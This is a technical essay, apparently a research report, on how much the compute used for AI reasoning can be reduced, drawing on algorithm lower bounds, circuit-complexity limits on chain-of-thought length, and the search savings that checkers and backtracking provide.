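One explanation for the slowdown is that few improvements are left to find. Liu (2021) tested this in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* by searching for the best published lower bound for each of the 113 families and calculating the ratio of the best upper bound to it. For 64 percent of the families, the two bounds grew at the same rate, and Liu classed these as optimal. For another 15 percent, the ratio grew more slowly than n. Only four families had a ratio large enough to allow an exponential improvement.

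"Optimal" here ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 100n steps is as optimal as one that takes n, although the compression factor between them is 100. The bounds also apply only to exact answers on the worst inputs, in a stated model of computation. For example, any method that sorts by comparing items needs about n log n comparisons, or 20 million for a million items. If the items are whole numbers from a limited range, counting sort can instead sort them by tallying how often each number occurs, which takes about four million steps. Textbook problems are also unusually well studied, as Liu acknowledges, so the share of optimal algorithms is probably lower for other problems.

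Liu found that 15 percent of the bounds were conditional on either P ≠ NP or SETH. She treated NP-hard problems as having exponential lower bounds, which P ≠ NP alone does not imply. She also listed n² steps as optimal for sequence alignment, the problem of finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another, but that bound relied on SETH, which is now known to be false. Without SETH, the best bound in her list is n log n, which is lower by a factor of about 50,000 for an input of size one million. The refutation reopens the possibility of a faster way to align sequences but does not provide one. For matrix multiplication, Liu could list only the trivial bound, but OpenAI's lower bound of November 2026 closed the gap for arithmetic circuits.

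Saving operations can also require more memory. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) extended the survey to 118 families and found that in 17 percent of them, the fastest algorithm needed more memory than a slower one, so no single algorithm was best. In nearly 80 percent of the families, the growth rate of memory use had never improved.

### What approximation changes

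Both surveys left out algorithms that give approximate answers, which Branwen considers one of the most important ways around hardness. One such algorithm for the travelling salesman problem starts with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the cities. The tree can't be longer than the best tour, because removing one link from any tour leaves a set of links that still connects every city. Walking around the tree and back crosses each link twice, so the walk is at most twice as long as the best tour. Skipping cities already visited turns the walk into a tour without making it longer, provided that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The procedure takes polynomial time, and a refinement guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the best one.

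Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how common such gains are in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*. They collected 332 approximation algorithms for the same 118 problems and found that about a fifth of the problems had benefited substantially. Where approximation helped, the gains were often enormous. Finding the shortest tour of 85,900 cities took 136 CPU-years, while an approximation algorithm can handle 100,000 cities in minutes. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems became solvable in polynomial time, and the share of problems solvable in linear time rose from 35 to 43 percent.

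For 85 to 90 percent of the problems, however, approximation gave no noticeable speedup at any size or error tolerance. So approximation helps with hard problems less generally than Branwen's list might suggest, and Li and colleagues argue that we should doubt that deep learning will find good approximations for most problems.

That inference goes too far, because the study counts only algorithms with a proved limit on their error. It leaves out methods that almost always give excellent answers but have no such guarantee. The study also found no approximation algorithms for 60 of the problems, in part because yes-or-no questions have no natural notion of a nearly correct answer. Much of the work that uses a lot of reasoning compute has the same limitation. For example, one false step invalidates a mathematical proof, though a rough estimate of which step to try next can still shorten the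 search for a correct one.

### Old and new solvers on the same problems

Satisfiability and integer programming are both NP-hard, and their solvers give exact answers, so they are good tests of what is possible without approximation or a better worst-case bound. Integer programming finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns crews to flights.

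In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared satisfiability solvers from about 20 years earlier, running on new computers, with modern solvers running on computers from about 20 years earlier. They concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Thorsten Koch and colleagues measured the progress of integer programming solvers in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). Over two decades, hardware made the solvers about 20 times faster and better algorithms made them about 50 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 1,000 times. For linear programming, in which the variables can take any value, better algorithms made the solvers about nine times faster.

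A factor of 50 is 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 22 percent a year. Sherry and Thompson's method would count none of it, because the worst case remained exponential. Koch and colleagues consider the figure an underestimate, because modern solvers finish in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time. The average excludes these problems because they have no measurable ratio. They probably have the largest compression factors, since a smaller branching factor saves the most computation where the search was longest.

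### Problems that are hard on average

Real scheduling and planning problems have regularities that a solver can exploit. Random problems have much less structure, and some of them appear to be hard on typical inputs, not only on the worst ones.

A coin toss decides whether each pair among n points is joined, and the task is to find a large independent set, meaning a set with no two points joined. A greedy algorithm considers the points one at a time and keeps each one that isn't joined to any it has already kept. After it has kept k points, a new point qualifies with probability 1/2^k, so the set stops growing at about log₂ n points. The largest independent set is almost twice that size for very large n. For a million points, the greedy algorithm finds a set of about 20, while the largest has about 33.

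In 1976 Richard Karp asked whether any efficient algorithm could reliably beat the greedy one by a fixed percentage, however small. The question is still open, according to *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (Dhawan, Kızıldağ and Maitra, 2025), and most researchers expect the answer to be no. Proving that no such algorithm exists would also prove P ≠ NP. A statistical-computational gap is the difference between the best solution that exists and the best one that fast algorithms can find.

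The graph contains roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ independent sets of 30 points, but a random choice of 30 points is one of them with a probability of about 10⁻¹³¹. Extra search can improve on the greedy algorithm's 20 points. After ten greedy choices, about 1,000 points remain that are not linked to any of the ten. Listing every independent set among those takes a few hundred billion steps and finds about 15 more points, for a total of 25. The greedy algorithm reaches 20 in a few million steps, so the five extra points take about 100,000 times as much compute.

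Since a general proof of hardness is out of reach, researchers prove limits for particular kinds of algorithm. One method uses David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan's overlap gap property. In sparse random graphs, where each point has only a few links, very large independent sets tend to share either many points or few, never an intermediate number. Suppose someone replaces a graph's links a few at a time until all of them are new. A stable algorithm, one whose output changes only slightly when its input does, would at some point have to produce a set with an intermediate overlap with its first one. No very large set has such an overlap, so the algorithm must fail somewhere along the way.

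The greedy algorithm is not stable, because one changed link can alter all its later choices. Dhawan and colleagues therefore studied online algorithms, which receive the points in sequence and can't revise a decision. Their graphs have two equal groups of points with random links only between the groups, and the independent set must take a fixed share of its points from each group. When the share is half, they showed that an online algorithm can find a set about half as large as the largest, and that none can do noticeably better except with negligible probability, even with unlimited time for each decision. An algorithm that can use a limited number of future links can exceed this limit, but it takes more than polynomial time.

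These results are good evidence of hardness, but they cannot rule out an unfamiliar kind of algorithm that succeeds. For example, low-degree polynomials perform well on many other random problems, but they probably can't even match the greedy algorithm on dense graphs. So when one powerful class of algorithms fails, a simpler method from another class may still succeed.

### Two AI results from 2026

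Cryptographers want their problems to be hard on average, because every user's key has to be safe. Their schemes are therefore a severe test of whether a search that experts consider hard can still be compressed. Two AI results from 2026 show how much the answer can depend on whether a lower bound exists.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree in linear time without using randomness. The main ideas came from OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Aaronson calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades, but the possible speedup was tiny. Any algorithm has to read all m links, so m is a lower bound on the number of steps. A linear-time algorithm that uses random choices had existed since 1995, and the best earlier method without randomness took about m × α steps, where α is a function that grows extremely slowly.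 Cristian notes in *Can We Compute the Minimum Spanning Tree in Linear Time?* that α is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist. Ignoring constant factors, the new algorithm therefore reduces the number of steps by at most a factor of 4.

The other result concerned HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Breaking a key with k bits of strength takes about 2^k steps, so halving k reduces the number of steps to its square root. For a key with 128 bits of strength, the number would fall from about 3 × 10³⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹, a compression of 19 orders of magnitude. The research took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing,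 and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had proved a lower bound on the work needed to break it. An estimate of headroom based on earlier failed attacks would have been wrong by those 19 orders of magnitude. HAWK was a new, undeployed scheme, so the same error is less likely for problems that many people have attacked for decades, such as factoring.

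## How short can a chain of thought be?

The number of tokens in an attempt, one of the three factors in reasoning compute, has its own lower bounds. They follow from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer does a limited number of sequential steps for each token it writes, so a task in which many steps depend on one another can require a longer chain of thought as the task grows. The proofs show that the chain must grow, and sometimes how fast, but not how many tokens a particular task needs, so they leave considerable room for compression.

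### One pass through a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position collect information from earlier positions, and a second step transforms each vector separately. The last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a longer prompt makes the computation wider but not deeper. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers however long the prompt is.

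This limits what a single pass can do on tasks with high serial depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. Serial depth can be much smaller than the total number of steps. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds.

Complexity theorists study serial depth with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

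*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have on the order of log n bits for a prompt of n tokens, which is enough to count the tokens but not to store the whole prompt in one vector. Roughly, it replaces each transformer layer with layers of gates. Only attention combines information from the whole prompt, and it does so by taking a weighted average. Majority gates can add n short numbers in constant depth, so a constant number of gate layers can reproduce each transformer layer. The number of transformer layers is also constant, so the whole circuit has constant depth.

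TC0 includes sorting, multiplication and division, so a single pass can still do useful computation. The proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Each token the model writes is fed into the first layer of the next pass, so that layer can use a result that took every layer of the previous pass to compute. By writing 1,000 tokens, a 32-layer model can do up to 32,000 layers of computation in sequence.

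Showing that a task lies outside TC0 often requires an unproved assumption. One such assumption is that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input size. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers think NC1 is larger, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still listed the question as open in September 2026. Merrill and Sabharwal's conclusion that one pass can't solve every satisfiability problem relies on a different assumption, that TC0 doesn't contain all of NP.

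There are two ways to avoid such assumptions, and both weaken the model. One is to give every number inside it a fixed number of bits, however long the prompt. A single pass then lies in AC0, the same class without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably can't compute parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. The other way is to restrict attention.

### A lower bound on chain length

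In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied transformers with a restricted form of attention called hard attention. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, and each head normally averages over all earlier positions. Under hard attention, each head reads only the position with the highest score.

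It might seem obvious that such a model needs a long chain when every input bit matters. But every bit also matters for deciding whether a string consists entirely of 1s, and one head can do that without any chain, by attending to a 0 if there is one. The whole input can influence where a head points, so the proof has to rule out clever pointing. For the parity of N bits, it works as follows:

1. Fix a small share of the input bits, chosen so that every number the model computes while reading the input depends on at most c of the bits that remain free. An earlier theorem guarantees that such a choice exists, and that c doesn't grow with N.
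2. Take the first token of the chain. For each head in each layer, find the position that could reach the highest attention score under any setting of the free bits. Then fix the bits, at most c of them, that produce that score. The head now reads that position whatever the other bits are. In a model with L layers of H heads, fixing at most c × H × L bits settles the whole token.
3. Do the same for every later token, including the answer.

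If the chain is short enough compared with N, some bits are still free at the end, but the answer can no longer change. Such a chain can't compute parity, because flipping any free bit changes the correct answer. The chain must therefore grow in proportion to N.

The argument gives a growth rate but not a useful token count. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, step 2 may use up 1,024 bits per token even if c is only 1, so the proof doesn't require any reasoning tokens for a 1,000-bit input.

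The same method gives bounds for three other tasks. The table omits constant factors.

| Task | Lower bound on chain length | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N: the parity after each bit |
| Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers | N (for the middle digit alone) | N log N: a method based on the Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | N | N: the lower half of the numbers, in order |
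| Whether a path connects two points in a network with E links and V points | E log V | E log V: a search outwards from the first point |

The row for multiplication suggests that current chains could be shorter. Amiri and colleagues inspected DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found that it used the schoolbook method, which takes about N² steps. For numbers of 1,000 binary digits, that is a million steps, compared with about 10,000 for the faster method, ignoring constant factors.

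No bound in the table grows much faster than the input. A chain can imitate a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer), with a length proportional to the machine's running time. So a proof that some problem needs a chain of length N² would also show that no Turing machine can solve it in far fewer than N² steps. Researchers have found such results extremely hard to prove, even for NP-complete problems.

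Amiri and colleagues also tested how much chains could be shortened in practice, using small transformers with ordinary attention. They trained two-layer models on the parity of up to 500 bits, with chains that recorded the running parity only after every k-th bit. The models succeeded up to a k of about 3, so the chains could shrink to about a third of their full length. On the median task, leaving out even every second number sometimes caused failure. These limits apply to very small models and one training procedure, and a deeper model might well skip more steps.

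### What happens without the chain

Amiri and colleagues' bounds apply to the worst case, so a model might still answer most inputs correctly without a chain of thought. He and colleagues study average accuracy for transformers with ordinary attention. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that constant-depth circuits can reach on inputs from a given distribution. Running a transformer a constant number of times is still a constant-depth computation, and three theorems follow from this.

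The Necessity theorem states that a model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if its chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens or copies of the question. The answer then comes from a constant number of passes over the question. The Depth theorem states that no constant-depth process can write convincing imitations of a successful model's chains. If a model is right 90 percent of the time on a task with a ceiling of 10 percent, the real chains and the imitations must pass some test at rates that differ by at least 80 percentage points on average. The Locality theorem states that a single pass can read the answer from the question and the finished chain, so all the sequential work beyond that pass happens in the chain. All three theorems hold regardless of how the model was trained.

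To test them, He and colleagues needed a task with a known ceiling on accuracy. Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 60 ways using an even number of swaps, and mathematicians call this set of rearrangements A5. The input is a random sequence of n of these rearrangements, and the task is to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying all of them in order. If TC0 differs from NC1, the ceiling for long sequences is 1/60, or 0.0167, the accuracy of guessing.

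Small transformers that wrote the running result after each rearrangement reached an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chains with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. They also trained models to answer without a chain, supplying the correct running result at every position during training. How far these models could keep track of the sequence depended on the number of layers:

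| Layers | Rearrangements tracked in one pass | Accuracy without a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | collapses at length 16 |
| 4 | about 30 | collapses at length 64 |
| 8 | about 110 | still 0.886 at length 64 |

Each doubling of the number of layers nearly quadrupled the sequence length the model could track. In principle, the length could grow even faster, because the rearrangements can be combined in pairs, like the additions earlier. Ten rounds of pairing are enough to combine 1,000 rearrangements, so a model with enough layers for ten rounds could do the whole task in one pass. The ceiling applies when the model's depth is fixed and the sequence keeps growing.

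He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write only some of the running results. None of these models did better than guessing, even when they skipped only every second result. But other four-layer models could track about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so these models had the capacity to combine two at a time. The training method probably failed to find the shorter chain.

Larger models also depended heavily on their chains. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, replacing the chain with filler reduced accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 in four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder competition, and by 0.69 on the 2025 problems. Shuffling a chain's sentences hardly changed accuracy, as we would expect if one of them states the answer.

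These losses don't prove that the problems require a chain, because nobody knows the ceilings of the two benchmarks. In a control experiment, He and colleagues gave the Qwen3 models two similar rearrangement tasks that constant-depth circuits can solve perfectly, and erasing the chain still reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. The models were working step by step even though a shortcut existed.

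### Shortened, latent and diffusion-style reasoning

Developers have tried several ways to shorten reasoning or remove it from the text, the simplest being to train or prompt a model to write fewer words. A proof by He and colleagues shows that any part of a chain that one pass could generate from the rest doesn't count towards their bound, so developers can freely remove restatements and polite phrases. They also argue that no training method can keep the number of tokens constant as a serial task grows. How fast the chain must grow is less certain. For the A5 task, they conjecture that it needs on the order of n / log n tokens, but they have no proof for ordinary attention.

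Latent reasoning replaces written tokens with the model's internal vectors. In one version, the model feeds a vector back into its first layer where a token would normally go. In another, it runs the same block of layers repeatedly. In both versions, each repetition adds serial depth, as a written token does, so the number of repetitions still has to grow with the size of a serial task. But a vector can carry much more information than a token. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. Latent reasoning could therefore shorten chains that are long because the model has to write down a lot of intermediate data. It can't remove steps that depend on the results of earlier ones, and a latent step through the whole model takes about as many operations as a written token.

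Some developers train a model to internalise its chain of thought by gradually removing the written steps until it answers directly. The model then does all its work in one pass, so it is subject to the limit on what a single pass can compute. Filler tokens don't raise that limit, because they add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

Diffusion language models start from a masked or noisy draft and revise many positions at each step. If the number of steps is constant, He and colleagues' ceiling applies here too, but if it grows with the input, the successive drafts can act as a chain. This is compatible with the theorem in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) that a diffusion model whose underlying network is in TC0 can solve only TC0 problems, even with unlimited steps. The theorem holds because the steps converge on a final distribution, and a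 constant number of them already gets close enough to it. But the proof assumes that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the problem, and a draft with room for more and more intermediate results breaks that assumption.

### Which tasks need serial computation?

The Serial Scaling Hypothesis makes the broader claim that for many important problems in machine learning, progress requires more sequential computation, and more parallel computation is not enough. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Examples include finding the output of a logic circuit in which each gate depends on earlier ones, and predicting the positions of many colliding particles. It is widely assumed, but not proven, that such problems are inherently serial.

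By this definition the A5 task is not serial, because combining rearrangements in pairs takes only a logarithmic number of rounds. He and colleagues call the same task "maximally serial" because they compare it with constant depth. A task can therefore be too hard for one pass of a fixed model and still be greatly sped up by parallel computation.

Liu and colleagues think that answering mathematical questions is probably inherently serial, because the quantities in a school word problem depend on one another much like the gates in an arithmetic circuit. They also cite an experiment on four mathematics benchmarks in which one longer chain beat a vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. This evidence is suggestive, but the hypothesis concerns the hardest instances as problems grow, and most of the questions people ask may be easier. For problems outside P,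 Liu and colleagues accept that the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation rather than its serial order.

To measure where chains of thought help in practice, Kurtulush gave three models the same questions with and without room to reason (*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, August 2026). Chains raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test knowledge. On a programming test, the effect ranged from a gain of 23.2 points for the largest model to a loss of 28.7 points for the smallest.

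The gains also varied with the number of calculations a problem needed. On GSM8K problems with a single calculation, Qwen-2.5-32B scored 54.2 percent without a chain of thought and 97.9 percent with one. On problems with seven or more, the scores were 7.1 and 92.9 percent, although there were only 14 such problems. The model has 64 layers, but it could reliably do far fewer dependent steps than that in one pass.

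The study can't show that serial depth caused the difference, because the longer answers also used more compute. It also relied on rough measures of depth and tested three older models that had not been trained specifically for long reasoning. The theorem behind the test doesn't show that depth was the cause either. Kurtulush calculated that it applies to these models only for prompts whose length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits.

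On MATH, the average chain grew from 558 tokens for problems with one equation to 839 for those with seven or more. If the number of equations is even a rough guide to serial depth, most of the tokens did not add dependent steps.

### What the bounds leave open

All these results limit the number of sequential passes, not the number of operations. A smaller model that can do each step correctly therefore uses less compute per token without needing a longer chain. Deeper models can also save compute. In He and colleagues' experiment, doubling the layers roughly doubled the operations per token but almost quadrupled the number of rearrangements tracked, which is nearly twice as many per operation. That comparison covers only models of two to eight layers on one artificial task.

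Removing redundant text could probably shorten chains a lot too. When He et al. cut off Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME problems after three quarters of their length, the correct answer appeared in 68 percent of them, and the model gave it in 60 percent. Some of the remaining quarter was presumably checking, which may be useful. If a chain has 1,000 dependent steps and each is right 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of such chains contain no error. For 90 percent to contain no error, the error rate must be about one in 10,000 per step, or the model must have some way to find and repair mistakes.

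The theorems set no minimum chain length for tasks of low serial depth. Because they describe growth rates, they also set no minimum for any single problem size.

### A worked example

In this example, a model with 100 billion active parameters now solves a task with 1,000 dependent steps in one attempt of 30,000 tokens. At 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the attempt takes 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. The table gives the reasoning compute needed for the same success rate under different assumptions, excluding the compute used for attention.

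| Assumption | Tokens | Operations | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chain | 30,000 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| One token per step | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 30 |
| Three steps per token | 334 | 7 × 10¹³ | 90 |
| One token per step, model a tenth of the size | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹³ | 300 |
| 30 steps per token | 34 | 7 × 10¹² | about 880 |
| 30 steps per token, model a tenth of the size | 34 | 7 × 10¹¹ | about 8,800 |

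If every step needs its own pass and the model stays the same size, the chain can't be shorter than 1,000 tokens. It can then shrink by at most a factor of 30, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Needing one pass per step is the natural reading of "1,000 dependent steps", but no theorem guarantees it for a real task of this size.

The lower rows need stronger assumptions. The figure of three steps per token comes from Amiri and colleagues' result for parity, and the figure of 30 comes from the number of rearrangements that He and colleagues' four-layer models could track. Both tasks have very simple steps. If a step is closer to a calculation in a word problem, even three per token looks optimistic, given how badly Qwen-2.5-32B did without a chain. The last row is the least certain, because a smaller model usually has fewer layers and so less capacity to do many steps at once.

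The model could also avoid the floor by writing a program. Amiri and colleagues mention tool use as one way around their bounds. If a 200-token program can carry out the steps, the model needs about 4 × 10¹³ operations to write it, and running it adds almost none. The compression factor is then 150, more than the one-token-per-step floor allows. The same program could handle a million steps of the same kind. A chain at the current rate would need 30 million tokens for those steps, so the factor would be about 150,000. This works only if the steps are regular enough to program in advance, as they are for parity or rearranging cards. It would not help much with a long mathematical argument in which each step needs a new idea.

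## How much can a better guess or a checker shorten a search?

Shortening a chain of thought reduces the compute for each attempt, but the largest possible savings come from needing fewer attempts. On a problem with many steps, a modestly better guess at each step can reduce the total compute by several orders of magnitude, and so can a checker that catches wrong steps early. Neither can reduce the compute below what it takes to write out one correct solution.

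### The 1/p law

Suppose that each attempt solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others, and that a checker can tell when an answer is right. The system always makes a first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails and the system is back where it started, so the expected number of attempts E satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E

which gives E = 1/p. Doubling p therefore halves the expected compute. Black-box search is the special case in which the guesses are no better than random. If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough. An operator who wants a 95 percent chance of success needs about 3/p attempts when p is small.

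Checking takes compute too. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies systems that use a little compute to score every answer and run a more compute-intensive checker only on the promising ones. Suppose that generating and scoring an answer takes 1 unit of compute, a check takes 10, and p is 1 in 100. Checking every answer then takes 1,100 units on average. With perfect scores, only the right answer would need a check, and the average would fall to 110. Better scoring can't reduce it below 110, because the model still has to generate 100 answers on average to get a right one.

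If the relationship between scores and correctness is known, the best rule is to check an answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds a fixed threshold. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to be given this relationship. It starts with a few answers and a few checks, and increases both until an answer passes. They prove that on average it uses at most 154 times the optimal amount of compute, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right.

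They compared the algorithm with the best policy that used the same numbers of answers and checks for every problem. That fixed policy used 2.9 times as much compute as the algorithm on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. A fixed policy has to allow enough answers and checks for the hardest problem, so it wastes compute on the easy ones. The comparison left out every problem that the model had never answered correctly.

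### A 20-step problem

Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row, and one wrong step ruins it. If the model gets each step right half the time, a whole attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, so the model needs about a million attempts. The table shows how that changes with a better guess or with a perfect checker after every step. It leaves out the checker's compute.

| Chance of a right step | What the checker examines | Whole attempts | Steps written |
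|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Finished answers | 1,048,576 | 21 million |
| 90% | Finished answers | 8.2 | 165 |
| 99% | Finished answers | 1.2 | 24 |
| 50% | Every step | 1 | 40 |
| 90% | Every step | 1 | 22 |

Raising the chance of a right step from 50 to 90 percent shortens the search by a factor of about 127,000. Adding the step checker instead shortens it by a factor of about 520,000, because after a wrong step, the search retries only that step and keeps the earlier ones.

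The solution still has 20 steps, so no row can go below 20. At 90 percent, perfect guessing would shorten the search by a further factor of eight, and at 99 percent by a factor of only 1.2. A model that usually succeeds at the first attempt therefore gains almost nothing more from better guesses, which come mostly from training. Only shorter attempts or fewer operations per token can reduce its compute much further.

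The step checker helps this much only because all 20 steps are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always gets 19 of the steps right and gets the other one right once in a million tries. Without a step checker, it writes about 20 million steps. With one, it still needs about a million tries at the hard step, so the checker shortens the search only by a factor of 20. A mathematical proof that depends on one unusual idea is closer to this case.

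### Checkers for unfinished answers

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves several results about such checkers, which it calls process verifiers. A perfect process verifier accepts an unfinished answer exactly when some continuation would make it correct. In the paper's simplest example, a model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the task is to write D zeros in a row. Checking only finished answers takes D × 2^D calls to the model on average, while checking after every token takes 2D. For D = 20, these are the 21 million and 40 steps in the table.

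They also prove that some tasks are hard without a process verifier. One is the knapsack problem, which is to choose numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. The model in this example can write any selection. Checking a finished selection takes only addition, but finding a correct one is NP-hard. With a perfect process verifier, it would be easy, because we could go through the list and include each number only if the verifier confirms that a solution would still exist.

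But a checker that can answer those questions is solving an NP-hard problem, and counting only the calls to the model leaves out the compute this takes. Total compute falls only if the checker needs little of it, either because the problem has helpful structure or because training has produced a good approximation.

Some errors take much less computation to detect than others. Two 7s in the same row of a sudoku are a visible contradiction, but a partly filled grid can break no rules and still have no solution. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) call detecting the second kind of error proactive verification and leave it as an open problem. Their small transformers had trouble even with visible contradictions, and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same position depending on the path that led to it. Blocking attention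 to earlier decisions removed this inconsistency.

### How checking errors accumulate

An imperfect checker can still save many steps on a short problem. Suppose that, in the 20-step example, the checker accepts every right step but also accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. About 91 percent of accepted steps are then right, so a run of 20 is entirely right 15 percent of the time. The model needs about seven runs and writes about 245 steps. That is six times as many as with a perfect checker, but far fewer than the 21 million needed without checking each step.

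With the same checker, only one 200-step run in 190 million would finish without a mistake. Long problems therefore require either a much better checker or backtracking, which means returning to an earlier step when later evidence reveals a mistake. Rejecting a correct step does less harm if the model can try it again than if the search rules it out for good, which may eliminate the only solution.

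*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies checkers that estimate the value of an unfinished answer. In the simplest case, that value is the probability that the model would complete the answer correctly. In one example, a model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is correct. If the checker overrates strings ending in *a* by 10 percent, the model picks *a* 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. In a string of 10,000 letters, that makes about 240 extra *a*'s, nearly five times the usual random variation.

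Every string the model writes is still correct. The errors distort the mix of correct answers, which matters if the goal is a representative sample but not if one solution is enough. The second example is worse for search. The ideal output contains about 73 percent 1s, but the checker's score always lags one token behind, so it doesn't help choose the next token. As a result, the model writes 1s only half the time, as it would without a checker.

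Their algorithm, VGB, fixes both problems by backtracking at random. At each move it either adds a token or erases the last one, and it is more likely to erase when the possible continuations score badly. The main theorem assumes that the estimated value of every unfinished answer is within a fixed factor of the true value, and that the checker for finished answers is exact. Under these assumptions, VGB samples correct answers in nearly the right proportions, in time that grows roughly as H³ for answers of H steps. For 200 steps, H³ is 8 million, while two choices per step would give 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible answers. A known refinement reduces the growth to H².

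The first assumption is hard to meet, because learned checkers can be badly wrong on unusual answers. A second theorem requires only that the errors be small on average over good answers. The running time then grows as H⁵, and the theorem guarantees only that VGB gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing. In experiments, VGB usually matched the intended mix of answers better than simpler methods but needed more compute, though it found correct answers faster on one artificial task designed to delay the checker's feedback.

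Botta and colleagues' experiments show that the model can also be the bottleneck. They trained a very simple checker to spot errors in nested brackets. On prompts where the model had previously gone wrong, backtracking raised accuracy from 33 to 92 percent. They then asked CodeLlama, a programming model, to write test cases for a function. A trained checker raised the share of distinct, correct cases from 66.0 to 71.4 percent, and an exact checker raised it only to 71.9 percent.

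### Measured savings from tree search

Savings on ordinary benchmarks are much smaller than in the 20-step example. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that keeps at most a fixed number of unfinished answers at each depth. It repeatedly extends one of the most promising answers by a step, and it can return to a shallower answer as long as no greater depth is full. If it keeps eight answers at each of 16 depths and stops after 16 finished answers, the basic version writes at most 144 steps. A full tree with only two options per step would have 65,536 paths.

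They tested it with Qwen3-14B, an open model, on competition mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The table compares settings with similar average accuracy. Best-of-N writes N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search keeps the best few unfinished answers at each step and never backtracks. Monte Carlo tree search can backtrack but doesn't limit the number of answers at each depth.

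| Older method | Its accuracy and tokens | New method | Compression in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, N = 8 | 38.3%, 17,190 | 38.3%, 5,590 | 3.1 |
| Beam search | 41.3%, 20,760 | 42.5%, 12,600 | 1.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 41.2%, 115,410 | 42.5%, 12,600 | 9.2 |

These token counts leave out the checker. The same model acted as the checker and reasoned at length before judging, while the model writing the answers did not. Best-of-N needs one judgement per finished answer, but the new method needs one per step, so it may reduce total operations by much less than a factor of 3.1, or even increase them. The comparison with Monte Carlo tree search is fairer, because that method also checks unfinished answers.

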